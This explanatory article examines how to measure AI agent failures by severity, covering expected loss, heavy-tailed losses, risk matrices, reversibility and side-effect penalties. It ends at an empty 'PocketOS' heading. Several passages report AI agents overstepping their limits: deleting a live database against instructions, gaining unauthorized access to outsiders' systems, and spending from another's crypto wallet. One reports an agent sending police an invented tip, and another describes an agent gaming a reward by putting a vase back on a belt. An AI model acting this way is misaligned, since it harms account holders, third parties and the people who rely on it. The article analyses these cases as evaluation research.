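# Measuring AI agent failures by severity when losses are heavy-tailed

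## What does it mean to measure an agent's failures by consequence?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. A chatbot can only answer a customer's question about refunds, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and email the confirmation. This ability to act changes the risk, according to Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, because an agent's failure can cause a financial loss, a safety risk or the breakdown of a critical process.

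Researchers mostly grade agents by success rate, the share of test tasks that the agent completes. This measure counts all failures alike, so botching the layout of a report counts the same as wiping a company's customer records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real failure of the second kind, in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a similar incident involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, based on press coverage, and is weak evidence for the details.

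Measuring an agent's failures by consequence means recording how much harm each failure did and examining that harm as well as the number of failures.

### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Failure frequency is the number of failures per task, or per some other stated unit of use. Severity is how much harm one failure does, in money or on a stated scale. Their product is the expected loss per task:

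expected loss per task = failure frequency × mean severity

An agent that fails 2% of its tasks and loses $50 per failure has an expected loss of $1 per task, although each task loses either nothing or $50.

Failure frequency is not 100% minus the success rate, because an agent can reach its goal and still make mistakes along the way. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses two graders for each run, one to check whether the agent reached the goal and the other to flag what went wrong. The same mistake can also vary in severity. For example, one flagged mistake is to repeat a database write without checking whether the first attempt worked. Sometimes the write takes effect twice, which might give a customer two refunds, and sometimes the repeat causes no duplicate.

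A loss rate means little unless its author states the exposure, which is the amount of activity or value that could have suffered the loss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found those three, a fourth that it had identified in the meantime, and nothing else as bad. The rate in that larger pool is one per 120 million. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500, mainly because the larger pool contains so many runs that showed no sign of internet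 access.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

The standard account of how likelihood and harm fit together is much older than AI agents. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew many of their examples from nuclear power. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

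R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

To draw a risk curve from this set, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve gives the chance of losing any given amount or more.

Multiplying each probability in the same set by its damage and adding the results gives the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick did not accept that number as the risk. They found "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the products match, and they proposed "probability *and* consequence" instead. They thought a single number could not adequately describe risk. Even one curve was not enough, since nobody knows the true frequencies exactly, so they drew a family of curves for different degrees of confidence.

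They also added a catch-all entry, scenario N+1, for everything the analyst has not thought of. The analyst always knows that this scenario has not happened yet, and they argued that this evidence can be weighed like any other with Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of new information). This entry deserves attention with agents because a new generation has a short record, so the fact that the scenario has not happened yet may be very weak evidence.

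### Three claims that sound alike

Calling a new generation of agents safer can mean that its failures are rarer, that its worst failure is less severe, or that its expected loss per task is lower. Risk researchers have used "risk" for each of these quantities. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* reproduces eleven formal definitions that Vlek compiled in 1996, including the probability of an undesired consequence, the seriousness of the worst possible consequence, and probability multiplied by seriousness.

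A new generation of an agent can fail less often than the previous one and still lose more money on average. In this invented example, each task has at most one failure. Generation A fails 20 times per 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs $50. Generation B fails 5 times per 1,000 tasks. One in 500 of its failures costs $200,000, and the rest cost $50 each.

| | Generation A | Generation B |
|---|---|---|
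| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 5 |
| Worst failure | $50 | $200,000 |
| Mean severity | $50 | $449.90 |
| Expected loss per task | $1.00 | about $2.25 |
| Chance that a task loses $50 or more | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a task loses more than $50 | none | 1 in 100,000 |

B's mean severity is $449.90, of which the rare failure contributes $400 ($200,000 divided by 500) and the ordinary ones $49.90. Multiplying this by a frequency of 0.005 gives an expected loss of about $2.25. So B fails a quarter as often as A but costs more than twice as much on average. The last two rows are points on the two risk curves and show that the curves cross, with B better than A for small losses but worse for large ones. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a similar pair of designs, whose risks clearly differ although neither can readily be called larger.

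Suppose a tester runs B on 10,000 tasks. The chance that the costly failure never appears is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. The tester then sees about 50 failures at $50 each, calculates a loss of $0.25 per task, and concludes that B's losses are a quarter of A's. In the other 10% of cases, at least one costly failure appears and the measured loss jumps above $20 per task. A test of this length is therefore very unlikely to give a figure near the true $2.25. To have a 95% chance of seeing the costly failure at least once, the tester needs about 300,000 tasks. This example has only two possible losses. The average is even harder to estimate under a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few losses of no fixed size can make up most of the total.

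Whether B is better than A also depends on how much B's costly failure costs, which the tester will probably never observe. At $50,000, B's expected loss would be about $0.75 per task, lower than A's, even though B's worst failure would still be a thousand times larger than A's. The two expected losses would be equal at about $75,000. An agent that fails 40 times per 1,000 tasks at $40 each has a smaller worst failure than A but a higher expected loss, $1.60 per task.

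At least one developer has described a real model in terms that resemble generation B, claiming rarer failures but not lower risk. In the April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a uniquely low rate of reckless or destructive actions, but more dramatic consequences when they did occur. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update covers only the risk of an AI acting against the organization that uses it, and excludes honest mistakes. Both assessments are judgements with no loss figure behind them, so they do not establish that expected loss per task rose.

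### Grades, money and harms without a price

The example works because every loss is in dollars. Many severity ratings for agents instead use grades such as low, medium and high. These grades form an ordinal scale, which ranks them but doesn't fix the size of the steps between them. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes qualitative risk assessment as a method that gives its results in adjectives, calling a risk "small" or bigger than another.

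Grading failures as low, medium or high is reasonable when nobody knows the size of the losses, but an average of these ordinal grades depends on the numbers someone chose for them. Suppose agent X has two medium failures, and agent Y has one low and one high. If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3, the agents tie at 4. If they score 1, 2 and 10, Y is far worse, with 11 against 4. If they score 1, 5 and 6, X is worse, with 10 against 7. All three scorings respect the ranking, and nothing in the grades favors one over the others.

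Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a $50 failure counts as low and a $200,000 failure as high, generation B comes out about four times *safer* than generation A. This is because one $200,000 failure equals four $50 failures on those weights, although it equals 4,000 of them in money.

A grade can also include factors other than harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases its ratings, which it describes as illustrative and unvalidated, on the scope of the possible harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the time, and the chance of detecting the problem before harm occurs. Scope and reversibility describe the damage, but the chance of detection at least partly affects how likely the damage is, so multiplying such a rating by a failure frequency risks counting some of the likelihood twice.

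Measuring harm in dollars avoids the arithmetic problem, since a dollar is the same size everywhere on the scale, but somebody has to put a price on each harm. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, lists physical, financial, privacy, psychological, reputational and societal harms, and only the financial ones come with a dollar figure. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, whose consequences are $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment. Kaplan kept these components separate instead of adding them up. He and Garrick had already treated loss of life and loss of property as separate axes of damage in 1981.

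Death is the hardest case, though government agencies price it in a limited sense. They compare safety rules using a "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying. That figure helps in choosing between two crash barriers, but it is not the price of a particular person's death, and an evaluator who enters it in a table of agent losses has made a moral choice as well as an accounting one. Lost privacy is hard to price for a different reason. A hospital whose agent leaks a patient's records can add up its own legal fees and the cost of notifying people, but the patient's loss depends on who reads the records, perhaps years later, and no one can undo the leak.

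A failure can matter even when it loses no money. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an agent that needed test tokens for a task searched for funded cryptocurrency wallets and spent from one without authorization. The tokens had no market value, so no money was lost, but the same behavior in an account with real money would be theft. OpenAI objected that the model had substituted its judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission.

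Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, during an evaluation, sent police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The message landed in spam and never reached the investigation, so the severity is close to nil if an evaluator scores only what happened. An evaluator who scores what could plausibly have happened would count wasted police work and perhaps suspicion of an innocent person. Either convention is defensible, but an evaluator who switches between them can make a model look better or worse at will.

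### One number or two?

One reason to report frequency and severity separately is that, as TU Delft notes, an expected value does not show whether many small losses or a few enormous ones produced it. Small losses call for better training or review, while enormous ones call for tighter permissions and backups. Another reason is that testers have much more evidence about frequency than about severity. After 10,000 tasks, the tester of generation B knows the failure frequency fairly well but knows almost nothing about mean severity. Multiplying the two gives a figure as unreliable as the severity estimate, and readers cannot tell this from the figure alone.

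An operator deciding whether to replace A with B still has to weigh frequency against severity, because the two curves cross. An explicit number lets others see that weighting and dispute it. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the curves can be reduced to single numbers by assigning a utility to each level of damage and averaging, but warned of "a great loss of information". But separate figures make selective reporting easier. B's developer could truthfully advertise a 75% drop in failures without mentioning their severity.

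In practice, people mix the two approaches. Rabanser and colleagues multiply violation probability by mean severity to get a safety score, but leave that score out of their overall reliability average to avoid obscuring rare catastrophes. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who had rejected it as a definition of risk. Two of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are about expected harm, and two others are about whether safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm.

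Expected loss per task is a more reliable guide for a company that runs many tasks than for one that runs few. A company that runs 10 million tasks a year on generation B should expect about 100 of the costly failures and a total loss of about $22.5 million, against $10 million with A. If the failures are independent, B's total will typically vary by only about a tenth from year to year, so this company can rely almost entirely on expected loss per task. In 99 years out of 100, a small firm that runs 1,000 tasks a year pays about $250 with B and $1,000 with A. In the other year, B costs it $200,000. B's expected loss is $2.25 per task for both companies, but only the larger one can budget for it.

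Expected loss per task, which combines the frequency and severity of failures, is the right figure for judging whether agents are doing less damage overall, because multiplying it by the number of tasks gives total damage. But it is only as reliable as its severity estimate, and a short test provides almost no data on severity.

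## What do severity scales from software operations and safety engineering offer?

Engineers in older fields also have little data on the severity of rare accidents. They grade each failure against written criteria instead of waiting until they have enough losses to average. Agent evaluators can borrow those criteria, but they have to check what each scale grades. A high grade may refer to an outage in progress on one scale, an injury that has not happened yet on another, and a flaw that nobody has exploited on a third.

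### How five scales assign a grade

Software teams give a live incident a severity level, or SEV, which determines who has to respond and how fast. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy*, a practitioner's essay, describes the usual scale, which runs from SEV-0 for a total outage, through SEV-1 for a critical degradation that affects most users, down to SEV-4 or SEV-5. Many companies start at SEV-1 instead. Each company writes its own definitions, so a SEV-2 at one may be a SEV-3 at another. The level depends mostly on scope and duration, which staff can often estimate within minutes.

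Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method common in carmaking and other manufacturing, starts before anything has gone wrong. A team lists the ways in which each part of a product or process could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the cause arises) and for detection, where 10 means existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number.

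MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, has four severity categories. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The loss threshold is $1 million for Critical and $100,000 for Marginal, and smaller losses are Negligible. The assessor then combines the category with a probability level, from Frequent to Improbable, in a table called a risk matrix, which gives the overall risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low.

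IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) that grade how reliable a protective function must be. To choose a level, the assessor can consider how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the accident, and how likely it is without protection. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per demand. Each higher level lowers that range tenfold, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Engineers can use the levels in calculations because the steps have a fixed size. A company could set a similar target for a filter that blocks an agent's mass deletions, although the level would describe the filter rather than the agent.

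The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. The assessor records how hard the attack is, for example whether the attacker needs an account, and how much it would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Version 4.0 separates damage to the system the attacker breaks into from damage to systems beyond it, as the software-security foundation OWASP explains in its scoring guide for agents. Scores of 9.0 or more are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. The base score does not include how many companies run the software or how much money they would lose.

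### Multiplying grades

Suppose an FMEA team scores failure P at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and failure Q at 3, 4 and 3. Both have a risk priority number of 36 (9×2×2 and 3×4×3), so the team would give them equal priority.

Two failures with the same risk priority number can have different expected losses, and which loss is larger depends on the values behind the ratings. In this invented example, failure P is rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and failure Q is rated 3, 4 and 3, so both have a risk priority number of 36. Severity 9 stands for a loss of $1 million and severity 3 for $1,000. Occurrence 2 is one failure in 100,000 tasks, and occurrence 4 is one in 1,000. Checks miss 5% of failures at detection 2 and 10% at detection 3. P then costs $0.50 per task on average ($1 million × 1/100,000 × 5%), and Q costs $0.10. If severity 9 stands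 for $100,000 instead, P costs $0.05, which is less than Q, but both risk priority numbers are still 36.

Wolters Kluwer, a professional publisher, compares arithmetic on risk grades to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. Grades are even less suited to such arithmetic because, unlike degrees, they don't have equal steps. The publisher criticizes an example matrix from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority that scores a remote, hazardous event as twice as risky as an improbable, major one. In 2019, the American and German car industries dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook and adopted a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

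### Cox's case against risk matrices

A lookup table avoids the multiplication but can still rank risks wrongly. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One cause is range compression, in which very different risks share a grade. Under MIL-STD-882E, for instance, losses of $10 million and $10 billion are both Catastrophic.

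A risk matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example from an earlier edition of the military standard, in which the matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, notes that Cox's proof of such errors assumes that probability and impact are independent and evenly spread. When severe failures tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, the ranking can be worse than random.

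For example, a company might call a failure frequent if it occurs in more than 50 of 1,000 tasks, and costly if it loses the company more than $500. It would then grade a failure High if both apply, Medium if one does and Low if neither does.

| Failure | Per 1,000 tasks | Cost | Grade | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 65 | $100 | Medium | $6.50 |
| Duplicate order | 35 | $400 | Low | $14.00 |
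| Lost shipment | 10 | $650 | Medium | $6.50 |

Duplicate orders get the lowest grade even though they cost more than twice as much as either of the other failures. The matrix never ranks them above wrong discounts, which a coin toss would do half the time. Agents could well have a similar mix of failures, in which the rarer ones are more severe. Anthropic claims that failures in Claude Mythos Preview are rarer but more dramatic than in earlier models, though this compares generations of a model rather than hazards within one system.

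Cox also objected that a company cannot divide its safety budget well from the categories alone, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk, because grading an uncertain consequence takes subjective judgement. The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes a review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices, and lists another known fault, centering bias, which is the tendency of raters to avoid the ends of a scale.

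Defenders of matrices reply that coarse grades help a group reach a decision quickly. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, acknowledge that a matrix allows an "at a glance" assessment. They also note that most of the criticism concerns matrices with numerical axes, while many organizations use verbal ones. They ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In one, 1,426 people in Britain answered questions about hypothetical flood risks presented either in one of three matrix designs or in a short text. Across the experiments, people did not always understand matrices better than text. Labels that showed the true growth between levels, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, improved understanding. The experiments tested only comprehension, so they don't show whether a matrix makes decisions faster or better.

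The defense of coarse severity scales is strongest for SEV levels. An engineer paged at 3 a.m. has to decide whether to wake colleagues, and choosing one of four levels in two minutes is more useful than getting a loss estimate the next week. SEV levels are poorly suited to comparing two generations of an agent, because range compression hides differences among the largest losses, which may decide the comparison.

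### Scales adapted to AI

OWASP has built the most detailed adaptation for agents. Version 0.8 of its scoring system, AIVSS, came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS score of a flaw and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T] × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. These factors include autonomy, access to tools, lasting memory, changing identities, work with other agents and self-modification. T ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one already in use. M ranges from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

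In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 (Low), but with F at 6.5, T at 0.97 and M at 1, its final score is 7.1 (High). OWASP concludes from such cases that the company should restrict the agent before it patches the flaw.

The AIVSS formula also compresses the range of scores. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, spread over all four severity bands, but their final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* also grades all twelve agent failures in its table Critical or High. An agent that deletes active files because their names match "old" gets the same High as one that marks a task complete without solving it. Strong safeguards cap an AIVSS score at 6.7, so a flaw behind them cannot rate above Medium, however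 much damage it could do. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier behind this cap provisional and says it came from design consensus.

OWASP warns users not to average its ordinal scores and tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. The same warning applies to the ten factors, but the formula adds and multiplies them.

Small disagreements about those factors can change the severity band. In the example of the shifting goal, OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goals. Under the rubric, an agent gets a full point if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half a point if it can update only its own prompts or settings. An assessor who chose half a point would get 6.7, or Medium. OWASP gives only one set of scores for each example, so the examples do not show how often independent assessors would disagree.

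The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades harm after it has occurred. Its scale grew out of *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that left severity to future versions. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes adding severity criteria and having a language model apply them to public incident reports. The model summarizes the harms, then grades them in a separate request that leaves out the original reports' commentary, which had caused errors. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the scale now has 13 categories of harm, each with five grades from Negligible to Catastrophic. Mylius does not claim that a grade means the same in every category, so grades for privacy and financial harm cannot be added together.

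Scales can use the same word for very different amounts of harm. A related five-grade scale from MIT FutureTech reserves "Catastrophic" for events such as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Under MIL-STD-882E, one death or $10 million in losses is enough for that grade, so the financial thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. Almost any failure of a company's agent would fall far below the top grade on MIT FutureTech's scale.

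MIT has tested agreement between raters, though only on a small sample. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded 10 incidents in ten harm categories, which produced 100 pairs of grades. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31. This statistic squares the number of grades between two ratings, so that large disagreements count more, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

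κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0, so a score of 0.31 means the reviewers disagreed about 69% as much as chance would predict. MIT describes that level as "Fair". Several language models matched or beat it, but it is a low bar. The comparison was also uneven, because MIT compared the models with the consensus the reviewers reached after discussion, but compared the reviewers with each other before discussion. In earlier spot-checks, Mylius found that the tool's grade for about 20% of incidents might differ from a human's by one or two points, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

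Other proposals rest more on argument than on tests of whether assessors agree. An essay on tianpan.co proposes that engineers consider whether a failure hits scattered sessions or a whole group of users, whether the output is wrong or merely different in style, whether users see it, and whether the damage stops once staff fix the cause. It cites cases including a law firm whose research assistant put three invented citations into a court filing. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI failures into 29 groups drawn from more than 1,200 incidents. It combines likelihood and impact, adjusts the result for context, governance and technical exposure, and uses simulations to estimate how much the score could vary. The scores are meant to be reproducible, but the simulations start from grades that an assessor chose, so they cannot show whether a second assessor would choose the same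 ones.

### One leak under three scales

In this invented incident, a retailer's AI purchasing agent is supposed to email an order to a packaging supplier. It picks the wrong contact and the wrong file, so another supplier receives the names, addresses and phone numbers of 4,000 customers. That supplier deletes the file the same day. No service goes down, and the retailer spends $30,000 on legal advice and notifying its customers.

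| Scale | What the assessor considers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| SEV ladder for outages | Which services are down, and for how many users | Lowest level, or no incident |
| MIL-STD-882E | Injury, environmental damage and money | Negligible |
| CVSS 4.0 | What an attacker could do with the flaw | High (8.7) |

The SEV grade is low because every system works, although a company whose definitions cover data exposure might declare a SEV-1. Under MIL-STD-882E, $30,000 is well below the $100,000 threshold, and the standard has no category for lost privacy. But its grades depend on what a hazard *could* cause. An assessor who thinks a leaked address could lead a violent ex-partner to someone's door might rate the leak Catastrophic, moving it from the bottom of the scale to the top. This is an example of Cox's point about subjective inputs.

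CVSS scores only flaws that an attacker can exploit. This leak was accidental, so it would get no score unless an outsider could also trigger the error. The score of 8.7 assumes the assessor finds that anyone who can email the agent can persuade it to send out the customer list. That attack works over the internet, needs no account or help from staff, and exposes confidential data without altering or disabling anything. The supplier's prompt deletion of the file does not change the score.

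With the default threat value and no safeguards, OWASP's formula would raise the 8.7 score to 9.0, or Critical, once the ten factors add up to 2. An agent that acts without approval and takes instructions in ordinary language already reaches that total.

### Authority, chains and copies

A failure's severity depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it and how far it spreads. Several of these scales cover some of that, but they are less suited to three features of agents.

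An evaluator should record an agent's authority separately from the harm it did, since a well-supervised agent and an unsupervised one can cause the same $30,000 loss. An agent that can only draft emails can't send out a customer list without an employee, while one that can also make payments might send money to the wrong supplier next time. Among the older scales, MIL-STD-882E comes closest to measuring authority. For software, it replaces the probability level with five control categories, which range from autonomous control with no chance for anyone to intervene to no effect on safety. But an agent's authority can change during a task, for instance when it finds a password or gains a new tool. OWASP's factors for autonomy, tools and identity cover some of this.

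Agents also do harm through chains of actions. An FMEA team usually considers one failure mode at a time, but the purchasing agent did harm through a combination of steps. It looked up a contact, exported a file, attached it and sent it, and it may have had permission for each step. A CVSS 4.0 score can reflect damage that spreads to another system, but it does not record the order of the steps or show where a check could have stopped them. An evaluator needs the agent's full log to work those out.

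The same error can also repeat across many copies of an agent. If 500 retailers run this agent and each suffers the same $30,000 leak, every leak is Negligible under MIL-STD-882E, but the $15 million total is above the threshold for Catastrophic. IEC 61508 covers common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several backup channels at once, but only within a single protective system. OWASP's ten factors don't include the number of copies in use, and MIT grades incidents one at a time, so its scale doesn't capture harm that builds up across many events. The tianpan.co essay usefully distinguishes scattered failures from failures that hit a whole group, but it has no unit for the total. An evaluator needs two severity figures for such an error, one for a single leak and one for all the leaks it causes before somebody fixes it.

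## How do reversibility, spread and recovery time determine the damage?

A company often learns what a failure cost only weeks later, when the refunds and legal bills are in. Much sooner, it can learn from its logs whether staff could reverse the agent's action, how many systems and people the action affected, and how long normal service took to return. These factors largely determine whether a company loses an afternoon restoring a deleted database or loses months of records.

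### What to record

Reversibility is whether someone can restore the state before an action, and what they must spend or lose to do so. The evaluator should record which undo operation exists, when it expires, and the staff time, fees and lost data it would involve, because a yes or no omits these details. For example, restoring last night's backup at 6 p.m. brings back the database but loses the day's orders.

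Blast radius is how many systems, records or people one failure can affect. Investigators can use logs to count both how many the failure did affect and how many it could have affected with the agent's permissions. If an agent holds a password for 50 databases and wipes one, the counts are 1 and 50.

Recovery time runs from the start of the harm to the restoration of normal service. Recording when the harm was detected and when it was contained (stopped spreading) shows where the time went. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) gives such a timeline for an outsider's attack on Railway, a cloud hosting company. The attacker got in at 07:28 UTC on October 20, engineers noticed at 13:58, and the access ended at 09:24 the next morning. Detection took six and a half hours, and containment took more than 19 hours after that.

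### The same action in different environments

Deleting a file does almost no harm if its folder has version history, because anyone can restore it, but the deletion is permanent if there is no version history or backup. Reversibility therefore depends on the environment as well as the action, so an evaluator can't determine it from the name of a command.

Until late April 2026, whether a Railway customer could undo a deletion depended on how it was made. A customer who deleted a volume (the storage that holds a database) through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that deleted the same volume through Railway's API, the interface for software, destroyed it immediately. This is the company's own account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

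Whether a deletion can be reversed also depends on its type. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a command run inside a database destroyed a business's bookings and financial records. A reply said the company had safeguards against the deletion of a whole volume but could not roll back a command run inside one. The customer had no scheduled backups and began rebuilding the data from the database's own files. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent ran the command, but an agent with the same access could have.

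The time available to undo a failure is also limited. Neon, which supplies databases to Replit, typically keeps up to seven days of changes, so a deletion that could have been reversed becomes permanent if nobody notices it until the eighth day.

Some kinds of harm can't be rolled back in any environment. The attacker on Railway decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Customers can replace a stolen password, but they can't take back information the attacker has already unlocked with it. A payment to the wrong person is similar, since getting the money back usually takes a second transaction and somebody else's cooperation. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) applies the distinction between reversing an action and compensating for it to database design, pairing each step of a long job with a "compensating" step. A refund compensates for a wrong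 charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment because of it.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available measurement is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from its API customers and used Claude to classify each one. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, although Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

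The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of failures, and presumably somebody wanted to send most of those emails. The true share could be higher or lower, because Claude judged each call in isolation and could not tell real activity from tests. It also could not see every safeguard, so it may have labelled a deletion irreversible when the customer had a backup, or missed that a routine file edit had no backup.

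Even if few actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If each task takes 50 tool calls and each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks contain at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992^50). In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower the share of tasks affected. But software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and its long runs of file edits may pull the average rate down. An agent that answers customers' emails could easily have a much higher rate.

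### Formal measures of side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, have tried to define side effects without listing them one by one. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. They define the reachability R(x; s) of a state s from a state x as the expected value of γ^n, where n is the number of steps the best route takes and γ is slightly below 1. It is 1 if the system is already in s and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty averages the losses over all states S:

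penalty = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(0, R(x′; s) − R(x; s))

Here x is the actual state and x′ is the state after doing nothing.

If γ = 0.99 and restoring a deleted database from a backup takes 30 steps, the reachability of the intact database falls from 1 to 0.99^30, or about 0.74, a loss of 0.26. Without a backup it falls to 0, a loss of 1. The loss therefore depends on the environment, in this case on whether a backup exists, and is larger when recovery is slower.

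When a penalty compares an agent's effects with doing nothing, the agent's behavior can depend on when the inaction is assumed to start. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent was rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. When the penalty compared the result with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed the incentive to put it back.

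Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), looks at goals instead of states. It asks how much an action a changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, such as reaching some unrelated spot:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect on goal i after that choice. The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. This measure would therefore penalize an agent for obtaining an administrator's password, whereas relative reachability would not, because the agent has destroyed nothing and can reach more states than before.

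Both methods worked in small grid worlds, and Turner's worked even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. In a 2020 follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner's method avoided many side effects in larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, with a modest loss in performance.

Neither penalty measures loss. Relative reachability in this form weights every state equally, so losing three months of bookings could count no more than losing an arrangement of temporary files. Nobody can list every state of a company's computers, and a leaked secret counts only if the model includes what outsiders know. For real agents, a company can instead keep a log of undo options, reach and recovery times, which is a cruder record of the same things.

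### Designs for undo and confinement

Engineers have mostly worked on making actions reversible. *GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) proposes that a person check the results of an agent's action afterwards instead of reviewing its code beforehand. This is safe only if the person can reject the result, so the system pairs actions with undo operations where it can and otherwise limits the agent's permissions to confine the possible damage. The paper presents a prototype but doesn't measure whether it reduces losses.

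The agents in *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) repair faults in cloud systems and treat each attempted repair as a transaction. If an attempt leaves the system worse off, they undo it and try again. On two benchmarks, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. This doesn't prove that losses were smaller, but it suggests that undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

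Commercial platforms have built similar tools. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* (Brewster and Chávez) describes instant copies of files, versioned databases and isolated sandboxes. Railway lets users review a batch of changes before any of them takes effect. These tools protect only the routes they cover, and an agent can bypass them unintentionally by taking another route.

### PocketOS, April 2026

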